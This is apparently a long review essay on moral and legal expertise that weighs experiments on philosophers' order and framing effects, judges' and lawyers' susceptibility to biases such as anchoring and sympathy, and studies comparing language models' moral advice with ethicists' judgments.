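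Horvath and Wiegmann nevertheless think that their results give little support to the expertise defence, because nobody can tell without an experiment which influences philosophers resist. At best, they suggest, experiments might one day show that ethicists resist a particular influence better than laypeople in particular circumstances. This would be useful to know, but the expertise defence needs far more, because it is supposed to protect philosophers' verdicts before anyone has tested them.

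### How the defenders' replies hold up

Most of these cases, such as those involving runaway trolleys or sharks, are strange. Rini points out that when Rawls first described considered judgments, he limited them to cases that are "not especially difficult" and likely to arise in ordinary life. But moral philosophers use their verdicts about strange cases to build and reject theories, so they can't dismiss the experiments as unrealistic without giving up some of their own evidence. The disease problem is also much closer to a choice that a health official might face, and it produced the philosophers' largest shift.

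Rini objects more convincingly that philosophers and laypeople are doing different tasks. Singer has spent decades answering whether it is consistent to save a drowning child but give nothing to the distant poor. If someone asked him again, we would expect him to remember his answer rather than work it out, and the order of the questions shouldn't change what he remembers. Rini therefore argues that philosophers who show order effects probably either never formed a view about the cases or have unstable views. Neither would do much harm as long as they don't base theories on those views.

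The 2015 experiment counts against this reply, because the philosophers who claimed stable opinions were swayed as much as the rest. Rini answered that professionals may not like to call their own opinions unstable, so researchers should look for philosophers who use a particular intuition in their work and believe it is reliable. Schwitzgebel expects someone like Frances Kamm, who has published a lot on trolley cases, to give steady answers. But there are few people like Kamm, so an experiment on them could easily miss a real effect.

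The averages also don't show that order affects most philosophers. If changing the order raises the share who rate two cases alike from 54% to 73%, order must affect at least 19% of them. Schwitzgebel accepts this but replies that philosophers who resist one influence may be swayed by another, and that even a small risk adds up when an argument depends on several intuitions. For example, if each intuition had an independent 20% chance of being unstable, an argument that needed four of them would have only about a 41% chance of resting entirely on stable ones.

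Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood raise a different doubt, that answers given after each case may reflect learning. They count a result as a genuine order effect only if participants answer after seeing all the cases. The question about the doctrine of double effect met this condition, but its result failed to replicate. That somewhat weakens the case against philosophers. But specialists who already know the trolley cases are unlikely to have learned from them during the study. Learning also can't explain the gap between 79% and 32% in the disease problem, because those figures come from the first such scenario each participant read.

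Kauppinen objects that quick verdicts on isolated cases don't test the skill that philosophers claim to have. Ninety-eight seconds is certainly little time to reflect. But if careful comparison protects philosophers, then doubling their time and asking them to imagine variations might have helped at least a little, and there was no sign that it did. The experiment tested only part of what Kauppinen predicts, because it didn't tell philosophers which principle was at stake, place the cases side by side or ask how confident they were. Philosophers may still be good at discarding their bad intuitions later, when they write.

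The last reply is that the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference between the groups. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report a 95% chance of detecting what they treat as a small difference, but the way they coded their data makes that figure easy to misread. The share of participants who rated the push and the switch alike rose from 24% to 45%, which means the odds rose from 0.32 to 0.82, a factor of about 2.6. For the study to have a 95% chance of detecting a difference between philosophers and other academics, this factor had to be about 2.3 times as large in one group as in the other. The study could easily have missed a factor of 2 for philosophers and 3 for other academics.

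The order effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers than for other academics, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). Given the margin of error, the other academics' factor could be anywhere from slightly smaller than the philosophers' to more than twice as large, so philosophers may really be better at resisting the influence of order. They are much less likely to have a large advantage in resisting framing, because their framing effect was slightly bigger than the other academics' and the margin of error makes a much smaller one unlikely. Professors who specialised in ethics showed a bigger order effect than other philosophers, but this difference was not significant either.

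Low statistical power can't explain away the evidence against the stronger claim that training makes philosophers immune to irrelevant influences. Philosophers showed large effects, and detecting an effect within one group takes far fewer participants than detecting a difference between two groups.

### Ethicists' conduct and the Defining Issues Test

Philosophers do well on some other tests of thinking. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers outperformed comparison groups on short math problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than schoolteachers did. Two other kinds of research deal more directly with ethics.

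*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion* describes studies by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust on whether ethicists behave better than other people. In a comparison of missing library books, classic ethics texts from before the twentieth century seemed to disappear more often than comparable books on other philosophical subjects. Schwitzgebel and Rust also surveyed passers-by at a philosophy conference in 2007 about how ethicists behave. According to Tobia and colleagues, the philosophers who responded did not think that ethicists behave substantially better than other philosophers.

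Sneddon (2020) says that research of this kind has found no evidence that ethicists act better than anyone else, and notes that the participants were mainly English-speaking professors in North America. None of the measures is very good. Those based on library books are unreliable because students borrow ethics books too, and those based on colleagues' reports are limited because colleagues may know little about each other's private lives. The results are also weak evidence about ethicists' judgment, since judging well and behaving well are separate abilities.

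The other line of research uses the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire that the psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s. In its best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that might save his dying wife, and has to decide whether to steal it. Participants first say what he should do. They then rate twelve considerations, such as whether the community's laws should be upheld, and rank the four most important. The first-ranked consideration earns 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. The main score is the percentage of these points that go to considerations Rest classed as principled, rather than to those about personal advantage or keeping to the rules. Someone who ranks one principled consideration first, another third and no others would score 6 out of 10 on this dilemma, or 60%.

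Philosophers seem to do well on measures like this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention work by Rest suggesting that people with graduate training in philosophy give more sophisticated answers to moral dilemmas. But the score doesn't depend on whether a participant thinks Heinz should steal the drug. Two people who disagree about this can rank the same four considerations and get identical results, although at most one of them is right. The test also doesn't measure whether a participant would reach the same decision if the story came after a different dilemma or were worded differently. Philosophers also spend years learning to recognise the kind of consideration that earns points, which might raise their scores without changing their verdicts.

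## How judges and lawyers compare with ordinary people

Criminal lawyers spend much of their training learning to separate what a person did from what she meant to do, so asking them about intention is a natural way to test legal expertise. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde were the first to test professional judges on intention, and the judges answered much like the people Knobe had surveyed in a Manhattan park.

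In one study, 36 French judges with an average of almost 17 years' experience each read both versions of the story about the chairman. Most (86%) said that he harmed the environment intentionally, and 11% said that he helped it intentionally, compared with 82% and 23% of Knobe's participants. Knobe's participants each saw only one version, while the judges could have noticed that the chairman's knowledge and indifference were the same in both. Even so, 78% of the judges gave different answers to the two. The gap was smaller in a separate study of 59 French lawyers, of whom 59% called the harm intentional and 21% called the help intentional.

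Some philosophers think that people who answer this way are using the concept of intention competently, so the result doesn't show that the judges made a mistake. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde designed the case of the mayor and his highway to avoid this dispute. Whether someone broke a vase intentionally may depend partly on whether breaking it was bad, but it would be very odd if it depended on how much the vase cost. Thirty-two other judges rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the mayor had harmed the environment intentionally. The average was 3.33 when the work temporarily disturbed the animals and 5.18 when it killed them (Cohen's d = 1.06). The judges tended to reject the statement in the mild version and accept it in the severe one, although the mayor's state of mind was the same in both.

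### Whether the mayor did any harm

Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted?*, suspected that the mild version explained the result. In that version, everything goes back to normal once the road is finished, so a judge might think the environment was not harmed. She would then reject the statement that the mayor harmed it intentionally, whatever she thought about his state of mind.

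In Germany, 80 law students and 80 laypeople read the story. The laypeople's average rose from 4.48 in the mild version to 6.00 in the severe one (d = 0.98), while the law students' rose from 4.20 to 4.95 (d = 0.40), which was significant only on a one-sided test. Five of the 41 law students who read the mild version said they rejected the statement because there was no harm. Without those five, the students' averages were 4.50 and 4.95, and the difference was no longer significant. But the difference had only shrunk from 0.75 to 0.45, and a sample of this size can't reliably distinguish 0.45 from zero. Only one layperson gave the same reason, so it explains very little of the laypeople's effect.

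Their second experiment used four new stories in which the harm was plain. In one, a chief physician tests a new drug and his patients lose either a tenth of their hearing or all of it. Neither the 194 law students nor the 200 laypeople rated the worse harm as significantly more intentional. But the participants saw little difference in size between the milder and graver harms, which may be why severity had no significant effect. The law students rated the milder harms at 5.44 out of 7 and the graver ones at 5.75. *How Much Harm Does It Take?* (2025), a follow-up by Prochownik and other colleagues, increased the difference in perceived harm and still found no severity effect in legal experts or laypeople.

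In these later results, neither the lawyers nor the laypeople showed the bias, so the lawyers had no advantage. What counts as a mistake also depends on the country's law. German criminal law recognises forms of intention that cover some harms a person foresees but does not want. A German lawyer who says that the mayor harmed the environment intentionally may therefore be applying her country's law correctly, while an American lawyer who says that he harmed it purposely, as the Model Penal Code defines purpose, would be wrong.

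### Laypeople, two kinds of student, and judges

Tobia's experiment in *Legal concepts and legal expertise* included 211 laypeople, 237 law students, 195 students of other subjects and 131 American judges. They read about a chairman whose decision foreseeably injures people across a general area, and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how intentional the harm was. Tobia varied the severity of the harm and asked the question in either an everyday or a legal context.

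| | Moderate harm | Severe harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.61 | 5.45 | 0.84 |
| Students of other subjects | 4.69 | 4.80 | 0.11 |
| Law students | 4.22 | 4.19 | −0.03 |
| Judges | 3.38 | 3.26 | −0.12 |

Only the laypeople showed a significant severity effect. Its absence among the judges and law students is poor evidence that legal training steadies judgment, because students of other subjects were just as steady without that training. Those students may have differed from the laypeople because of their higher education or youth, or because of how Tobia recruited the laypeople. He found them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and he cites a warning that such participants may be more inclined to guess what an experimenter wants and act accordingly.

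Tobia's other results are better evidence. Law students' ratings averaged 4.48 on the everyday question and 3.96 on the legal one, and judges' ratings fell from 3.69 to 3.05. Laypeople's averages were 5.03 and 5.04, and the other students' averages differed by 0.43, which was not significant. People with legal training therefore seem to have a narrower concept of intention for legal questions, as the similarity theory predicts. Their answers also look closer to the law. Tobia thinks the injuries probably don't meet the test in tort, because it isn't clear that the chairman knew they were substantially certain, and because the victims were not in one specific place such as a workplace.

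But even on the everyday question, the judges' average was more than a point below the laypeople's. Perhaps judges can't entirely set aside the legal concept outside work, or perhaps people who are slow to see bad intentions are more likely to become judges.

Lawyers and laypeople also seem to disagree about what some punishments are for. A proxy crime is conduct that seems harmless in itself but is illegal because it stands in for a wrong that is hard to prove. In *Uncertainty and condemnation*, people were most willing to convict someone of a proxy crime when there were signs that he had also committed the underlying wrong. But laypeople and legal experts differed over whether the punishment was for the proxy or for the underlying wrong.

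### Anchors, outcomes and gruesome details

A lawyer can have the right concept of intention and still let irrelevant details affect how she applies it. In 2001 Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich published a study of 167 American federal magistrate judges that became the model for much later work. One test used an anchor, a number that pulls people's estimates towards it even when it is useless as evidence. The judges read about a man with severe injuries and decided how much he should receive. Some also read that the defendant had asked the court to dismiss the case because the damages could not reach $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. That argument was hopeless given the man's injuries, but the judges who read it awarded about $882,000 on average, compared with about $1,249,000 for the others. The judges also showed hindsight bias, but they were somewhat less susceptible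 to framing than people in other researchers' studies.

Teichman, Zamir and Ritov (2023), in *Biases in legal decision-making*, gave laypeople, law students and practising lawyers the same tests. An irrelevant anchor affected the laypeople and the students but not the practitioners. This result doesn't fit well with the magistrates' awards, though the two studies used different tasks, and a judge may take a number more seriously when it appears in a formal motion. Knowing the outcome affected all three groups similarly. The groups were also similarly reluctant to rely on inference, which makes people less willing to find against someone on circumstantial evidence than on direct evidence of the same strength.

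The practitioners included both prosecutors and defence lawyers. Teichman and colleagues found no sign that either role made lawyers more or less prone to the biases, although prosecutors were more inclined to call conduct negligent and to find facts that supported a conviction.

*The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (2020) compared 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people outside the profession. All three groups overestimated damage that was caused intentionally. Judges and attorneys showed less bias when they punished accidental harm and rated its severity, and their decisions were less influenced by gruesome descriptions and by their own physical arousal. This is some of the best evidence that professionals resist particular biases. It is also a good example of what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, since the same judges who were less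 influenced by gruesome descriptions still overestimated intentional damage.

Knowing the relevant area of law may help too. Schmittat and colleagues studied people's tendency to seek out evidence that supports their first decision and to rate that evidence more favourably. Judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers all rated supporting evidence more favourably than conflicting evidence. The bias was weaker among lawyers judging a case in their own field, such as criminal lawyers judging a criminal case. Lawyers from other fields were no less biased than laypeople.

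Greater knowledge does not seem to explain the specialists' advantage, since participants with more prior knowledge did not show less of the bias. In the main experiment, the researchers made some of the non-specialist lawyers feel responsible for the decision, and these lawyers did as well as the specialists. So at least part of the specialists' advantage seems to be motivation. If that is right, surveys may underestimate lawyers, since a judge filling in an unpaid online questionnaire has little reason to feel responsible for an imaginary defendant. Laypeople might also do better if they felt responsible.

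### Good and bad characters

Strohmaier (2020), in *Making sense of business failure*, tested whether a defendant's character affects how people judge his state of mind. In the scenario, a company director who is running out of money orders goods without warning his suppliers. He hopes to save the company, but it fails and the suppliers lose their money. The director is a good man in some versions and a bad one in others. In the earlier experiments, for example, he either helped to set up animal shelters or used his influence to block them.

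The final comparison was between 306 laypeople and 401 insolvency professionals from around the world, who averaged 22 years' experience. Most of the professionals investigate or decide directors' liability, the subject of the comparison, as part of their work.

| | Laypeople, good director | Laypeople, bad director | Professionals, good director | Professionals, bad director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
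| Damaged the suppliers intentionally (1 to 7) | 2.86 | 4.45 | 2.24 | 3.46 |
| Share of the damages he should pay | 66% | 78% | 35% | 46% |

The professionals were far more lenient than the laypeople, but the director's character made about the same difference to both groups. It even affected their estimates of how likely the company had been to fail. Professionals put the likelihood at 47% for the good director and 57% for the bad one. A researcher would therefore find a large difference between experts and laypeople when comparing their average ratings, but little difference when comparing the effect of character.

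The director's character may have some relevance here. In an earlier version of the story, the bad director said that he did not care about his suppliers at all, and indifference to a victim can be evidence about what someone was willing to bring about. To address this, Strohmaier added a passage showing that the director had taken careful advice. That counters the suspicion that he was careless, but is less effective against the suspicion that he didn't mind causing harm. Still, it is hard to see how carelessness or indifference is relevant to the company's chances of survival once everyone knows that experts had analysed the plan.

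The laypeople rated intention higher when the suppliers' losses were severe (4.00) than when they were moderate (3.28), but the professionals' rating was 2.85 in both cases. Strohmaier is cautious about this difference between the groups because it was not significant when all the states of mind were analysed together.

Judges also respond to people they like. Wistrich and colleagues gave more than 1,800 American judges invented civil and criminal cases, varying only how sympathetic a party was. The judges favoured the sympathetic party in every case, sometimes by a wide margin. Other researchers have questioned whether the information was legally irrelevant in all of the cases, and judges can properly consider a person's character in some discretionary decisions, such as sentencing. But some of the tasks involved interpreting and applying the law, which a person's character should not affect.

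### Political identity and speculators

Experimental evidence suggests that judges are less swayed by their politics than many people suspect. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and a sample of the public. In one problem, participants decided whether people who left water containers in the desert had broken a law against littering. The containers were for people crossing the border illegally in one version and for construction workers in another. Members of the public tended to answer in line with their cultural and political values, as did law students to a slightly smaller degree, but judges and lawyers did not.

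The judges were as divided as one would expect about climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, so they seem to have set their values aside only when making legal decisions, as Kahan's account of situation sense predicts.

Studies of real courts have produced different results. *Do judges hate speculators?* (Hornuf and Klöhn, 2018) reviews several, including one of 270 decisions by Portugal's constitutional court, which found that judges' votes were sensitive to their party ties. That study has an advantage over any experiment, because the judges were making decisions that mattered. But people rarely go to court over a case they are sure to lose, so published decisions include an unusually large share of hard cases, in which the law leaves the most room for politics. The share is probably even larger in constitutional courts. Kahan's results and the Portuguese ones could therefore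 both be right.

Hornuf and Klöhn tested whether judges are prejudiced against speculators, as German lawyers believe. Several practitioners had told them that a bank wins against an investor once it persuades the judge that the investor was a reckless speculator. Hornuf and Klöhn wrote three short cases in which someone claims damages, and asked whether the claimant's own carelessness should reduce the award. Each case had two versions, one in which the claimant was a speculator and one in which the claimant was someone else, such as a doctor or a long-term investor. The difference had no legal relevance. They gave the cases to 185 judges, and then asked 123 lawyers to predict what share of the judges had reduced the award.

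| | Lawyers' prediction, other claimant | Lawyers' prediction, speculator | Judges, other claimant | Judges, speculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 (hard) | 37% | 48% | 63% | 50% |
| Case 2 (easy) | 13% | 38% | 24% | 12% |
| Case 3 (easy) | 19% | 35% | 4% | 12% |

None of the differences among the judges was statistically significant, and in two of the three cases they treated the speculator slightly better. With only 25 judges for each version of the easy cases, the study could have missed a modest prejudice. But the lawyers and 247 law students predicted a large one, and the results for the first two cases don't look like a large prejudice hidden by chance.

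In the same experiment, legal training helped in the easy cases. Nothing in the facts of those cases could justify reducing the award, so they come close to having a single right answer. Students reduced the award 26% of the time, compared with 13% for judges and 12% for lawyers. In the hard case, which had no single right answer, students reduced it 51% of the time, judges 56% and lawyers 47%, and experience made no clear difference. The traditional account of legal training predicts this pattern.

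One personal trait did matter in the hard case. Hornuf and Klöhn asked the participants whether most people can be trusted. Judges who answered that one can't be too careful were about 29 percentage points more likely than trusting judges to reduce the award. The two groups did not differ significantly in the easy cases. The researchers were not looking for this effect and also tested several other traits, so the finding needs to be replicated. But it suggests that testing judges only for the prejudices everyone expects could miss others they have.

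### A war-crimes appeal and a road accident

Most of these studies give judges a paragraph or two to read and a few minutes to respond. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn wanted a task closer to real work, so they gave 32 American federal judges an appeal in an international war-crimes case, with briefs, precedents and the trial judgment on a tablet. The judges had 55 minutes to decide whether to uphold the conviction and write short reasons.

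The researchers varied a precedent and some legally irrelevant information about the defendant. The precedent favoured either the prosecution or the defence, but it was weak enough for a judge to distinguish, meaning that she could point to a difference between the earlier case and this one and decline to follow it. The irrelevant information made the defendant more or less likeable. The precedent had no measurable effect, but the information about the defendant changed the probability of a conviction by 45 percentage points. Law professors surveyed by the researchers had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

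About 16 judges considered each defendant, so a 45-point difference is only about seven votes, and the true effect could be much smaller. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's personal qualities. This is close to what the Legal Realist view predicts, which is that sympathy influences the verdict while the opinion cites only law.

Law students given the same appeal showed the opposite pattern from the judges. They tended to follow the precedent, and the defendant's personality made little difference to their decisions. This is a problem for researchers who use law students in place of judges. Students were more biased than judges in Kahan's study but less biased in this one, so no simple correction would turn students' answers into judges' answers.

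Spamann and Daniel Klerman later ran an experiment in which 61 federal judges had to decide which state's law governed a claim arising from an accident between two drivers from different states. Some judges applied a rule that selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others applied a standard that selects the law of the state with the most significant connection to the dispute. The researchers also varied which state's law these tests favored and which party was more sympathetic. They found only weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no clear sign that the rule constrained them more than the standard did.

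This result is surprising because applying a rule about where a car crashed is among the most mechanical tasks in legal work. But the three variations produce eight versions of the case, with seven or eight judges for each. The experiment is large enough to rule out the idea that judges apply such rules mechanically, but too small to show that the law makes no difference.

### When departing from the rule is a mistake

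Formalism means deciding by the applicable legal rule or precedent and disregarding sympathy and other non-legal considerations. In the war-crimes appeal, the students were more formalist than the judges. Whether this makes them better at judging depends on why the judges departed from the precedent.

Some departures from a rule's wording are plainly skilful. A judge who lets an ambulance into the park despite a "no vehicles" sign understands the sign's purpose. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues expected moral appraisals of people's states of mind and of the consequences to shape how participants interpret rules and statutes in general. If this is right, applying a rule always involves some moral judgment, and a person who applied only the words would lack part of the skill.

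This defence applies to part of what Spamann and Klöhn's judges did. The precedent made no difference to them, which is compatible with expertise. It was weak by design, and an experienced lawyer may see at once that it can be distinguished. A student, used to exams in which every document is included for a reason, may give it too much weight.

The 45-point difference is much harder to defend. A useful test is whether a judge could state her real reason in a public opinion. She could respectably argue that the rule exists to protect visitors and that keeping the ambulance out would endanger one of them. No judge wrote anything like "I would have convicted a less pleasant man", which is not a respectable legal argument. Spamann and Klöhn chose the information about the defendant because it had no bearing on the appeal. At a trial where his intentions were in doubt, it could be reasonable to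 treat his likeability as evidence that he meant no harm.

The road accident is less clear. Many American courts have given up the place-of-accident rule because it can produce arbitrary results, such as when two neighbours crash on a weekend trip across the state line. Many scholars and other judges would agree with a judge who resists the rule. But even though her criticism may be right, a trial judge whose state still has the rule is supposed to apply it, and an appeal court would probably reverse her if she didn't.

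Researchers could separate skill from sympathy by independently varying whether following the rule would defeat its purpose and whether the party who benefits from breaking it is likeable. Each would be true in half the versions of a case. Skilled judges would depart from the rule when following it would defeat its purpose, whoever benefits. They would also tend to agree on when to depart. If judges with identical files split evenly over whether to follow a rule, at least some of them are wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

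### Which differences come from training

In some studies, people with legal training seem to have a different concept than ordinary people do. In others, they seem more resistant to a particular bias, and in the rest, neither seems true.

| | Where professionals differ from laypeople | Whether law students already differ |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | They give lower ratings of intention when the question is a legal one | Yes |
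| Particular biases | Political identity affects their legal decisions less | No, or only slightly |
| | An irrelevant anchor affects them less, in one of two studies | No |
| | Gruesome language affects them less | Not tested |
| | They favour confirming evidence less, but only in their own field | Not tested |
| Neither | The side-effect effect is about as strong in French judges | Not tested in the French study |
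| | Knowing the outcome affects them as much | No |
| | A director's character affects them as much | Not tested |

The severity effect doesn't fit into any of the groups, because some studies find it in professionals, some find it only in laypeople, and some don't find it at all.

The right-hand column suggests when the differences arise. Law students already answer legal questions about intention differently from everyday questions about it, so if training is responsible, a few years of law school are enough. But politics and irrelevant anchors influence law students much as they do the public, while practising lawyers resist both, so law school alone doesn't seem to provide this resistance. Lawyers may acquire it through practice, or students who lack it may be less likely to stay in the profession. None of these studies followed the same people over time, so they can't distinguish between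 these explanations.

Lawyers may be best at resisting the influences that the law consistently tells them to ignore. No court may decide by party loyalty, and trial lawyers regularly argue about whether a jury should see gruesome photographs. But the law often makes outcomes and character relevant. A driver who kills someone faces a graver charge than one who drives the same way and hits nobody, and a judge may consider an offender's character at sentencing. Lawyers therefore have to learn when to take outcomes and character into account, which is harder than learning to ignore them. If this explains why lawyers resist some influences and not others, they should be better at ignoring outcomes and character in tasks where the law never makes either relevant. Nobody seems to have tested this.

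## Whom models resemble on moral cases

Much of the evidence that models are moral experts comes from asking people which of two answers they prefer. Some researchers have instead scored models' answers against what ethicists wrote about the same cases, or tested models for biases. Models do best when people rate their answers, but this is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence for expertise.

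### How people rate models' moral answers

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain why ten acts were or were not wrong. Some acts were harmful, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Two raters picked the best student answer about each act, partly by how much they agreed with it. The researchers also took GPT-4's first answer to each question. Then 286 American adults compared the two answers about each act. The researchers did not tell them that a computer had written half of the answers, and only seven guessed.

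The participants preferred GPT-4's answers on most measures. Scoring each choice of GPT-4's answer as 1 and each choice of the student's as −1 gives average totals over the ten acts of about 3.0 for intelligence, 2.1 for agreement, 1.2 for virtue and zero for compassion. Someone who agreed more with GPT-4 about six acts and more with the student about four would score 2 for agreement, so the typical preference was modest. Aharoni and colleagues report a large overall effect (r = 0.64), but r reflects how consistently participants leaned towards GPT-4, so it would still have been high if everyone had preferred GPT-4 only slightly.

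The comparison was also an easy one for GPT-4, since the students were beginners and people don't need training in ethics to know that armed robbery is wrong. At most, the result shows that the public preferred GPT-4's explanations of easy verdicts to the best ones from an introductory class.

In a harder test, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, and about equally nuanced. The difference seems to have been small. Maximilian Maier, who studies biases in models, told Dolan that people rate models' advice "slightly"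 above an expert ethicist's.

According to Scientific American, an early version of Dillion's paper claimed that models had in some respects "achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published title refers more cautiously to "perceived moral expertise". Appiah is also only one ethicist, writing for newspaper readers, and his colleagues might have given different advice. That people preferred a model's advice to his doesn't show that the model agrees with ethicists in general.

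His columns might also have been in a model's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using twenty dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release. Without knowing who had written what, laypeople chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 59.6% of the time, MBA students 51.3% and an expert panel of academics and clergy 55.5%. Only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant. Only 11 of the experts made these choices, and the margin of error for their result runs from about 34% to 75%, so they may have preferred GPT-4, Appiah or neither. When other participants rated single pieces of advice on a 7-point scale, the ratings for the two sources differed by about a tenth of a point.

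### Style, labels and perceived expertise

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues in the same journal, attributes the high ratings to style. The original study gives some reason to suspect this. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers had told GPT-4 to be brief. When participants later learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, most could tell which, and 70% of them mentioned word choice as a difference.

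The answers about the robbery show how hard it is to separate style from substance. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man and taken a hard-working person's money to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that the stolen money would perpetuate "a cycle of addiction and harm". Both condemned the robbery for what it did to the victim and what the money was for. GPT-4 sounded more like a textbook, though its mention of a right could count as an additional reason to condemn the robbery.

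Participants also agreed more with what GPT-4 wrote, but this may be because of how it sounded rather than what it said. Aharoni and colleagues note that readers may use word choice to judge the quality of a message. A better test would have GPT-4 rewrite the student's answer without adding reasons, and have a student put GPT-4's reasons into plain words. If participants then preferred the student's reasons in GPT-4's prose to GPT-4's reasons in plain words, style would be the better explanation.

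Meincke and colleagues reduced the difference in style by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. GPT-4's lead over Appiah in their study was small, but Appiah is also a much better writer and philosopher than a first-year student, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4's lead over the students came from style. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the advice and its delivery together.

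People's judgments of advice also depend on who they think wrote it. In a larger experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 642 laypeople chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time when it was unlabelled, but 46.8% when they knew that an AI had written it. *A moral Turing test* similarly found that people agreed more with justifications they believed were human, regardless of who had written them.

Even a rater who ignored style and labels could judge answers only by her own moral views, which is the problem McGrath raised about identifying moral experts. Most laypeople thought that Marvin had consented to surgery despite his doctor's lie, for example, so most would probably mark down an answer that gave the standard view among legal scholars. We would expect a lay sample to give high ratings to a model that judges as ordinary people do but writes better than most of them. High ratings are therefore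 at least as consistent with models resembling laypeople as with models resembling experts.

Developers also train models to produce answers that people rate highly, so the high ratings aren't surprising. Maier warns that a compelling answer can be unsound, and thinks researchers need to test models for inconsistent answers as well.

### Scoring answers against an expert's text

Comparing models' answers with experts' avoids relying on public taste. *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 51 dilemmas about research ethics, each published with an expert's opinion. In one, a graduate student works late and finds the final step in making a chemical compound. The next day, she hears the senior researcher she works with taking credit for it. The expert suggests having experienced scientists from a related field assess who contributed what.

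Du and colleagues gave the dilemmas to four models from 2024 and four people without expertise, then used software to score how closely each answer resembled the expert's text. A little over half of the score came from a tool that estimates similarity of meaning, and the rest from shared words, phrases and spelling. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, averaging 0.45, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lowest, averaging 0.41. The non-experts scored lower than most of the models on wording, but the gap was smaller on meaning.

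These scores are poor evidence of how well anyone judged the dilemmas. If the expert had written "The postdoc should share the credit with the student," the answer "The postdoc should not share the credit with the student" would use all nine of the expert's words in the same order but give the opposite advice. The answer "Her name belongs on the discovery too" would give the same advice as the expert but share only the word "the". A tool that compares meanings should do better with the second answer, but it may still give too little weight to the "not" in the first, since that answer is about the same people and the same dispute as the expert's.

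The method also favoured the models. Before scoring, Du and colleagues had models condense each expert's opinion into five short sections, from an introduction to key takeaways, and the models being tested wrote their answers under the same five headings. The non-experts were therefore scored on how closely their answers resembled expert opinions that a model had rewritten. Their answers were too short to divide into five sections, so the researchers compared them only on the section about key factors.

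It is also unclear what a good score would be. Two ethicists writing independently about the compound might choose different words, emphasise different facts and score no more than 0.45 against each other. Without a second expert's answers, nobody can tell whether the models reached expert performance.

The models resembled the experts more on which factors matter (0.44 to 0.48) than on what to do about them (0.25 to 0.30). This may be because models are better at recognising considerations than at resolving dilemmas, or simply because there are more ways to describe a solution than to list the facts it should take into account.

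### MoReBench and the philosophers' checklists

MoReBench, a benchmark that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, scores answers against a checklist rather than by how closely their wording matches a philosopher's. Philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each moral dilemma, such as whether an answer identifies everyone the decision affects. Another model decides whether each answer meets each criterion, and the more important criteria count for more. Leading models met roughly 60% to 75% of the criteria, which Chiu and colleagues took as a sign that models are still limited at moral reasoning.

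Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this conclusion is too pessimistic. A good essay on a dilemma doesn't mention every relevant consideration, so leaving one out doesn't show that its author was unaware of it. The philosophers were instead listing what a good answer should contain. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write checklists too, and counted how many of the philosophers' points appeared in them. The table gives the scores on 100 dilemmas.

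| Model | Open-ended analysis | Model's own checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The last four are small models that write much worse analyses than the others, but their checklists are about as good. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have learned most of the considerations that philosophers raise. That may be right, but it also means the checklist task barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Since a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B can score 86, a high score can't be a sign of much expertise.

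Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar also found 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's checklist and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. Most of the difference comes from criteria about how to write a good analysis. Models added many more criteria about practical wisdom and framing (2,559 against 542) and about admitting uncertainty (829 against 285). Models and philosophers added nearly equal numbers of points about consequences, duties, rights and the obligations of particular roles (1,448 against 1,330). Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' extra points may not count as moral considerations.

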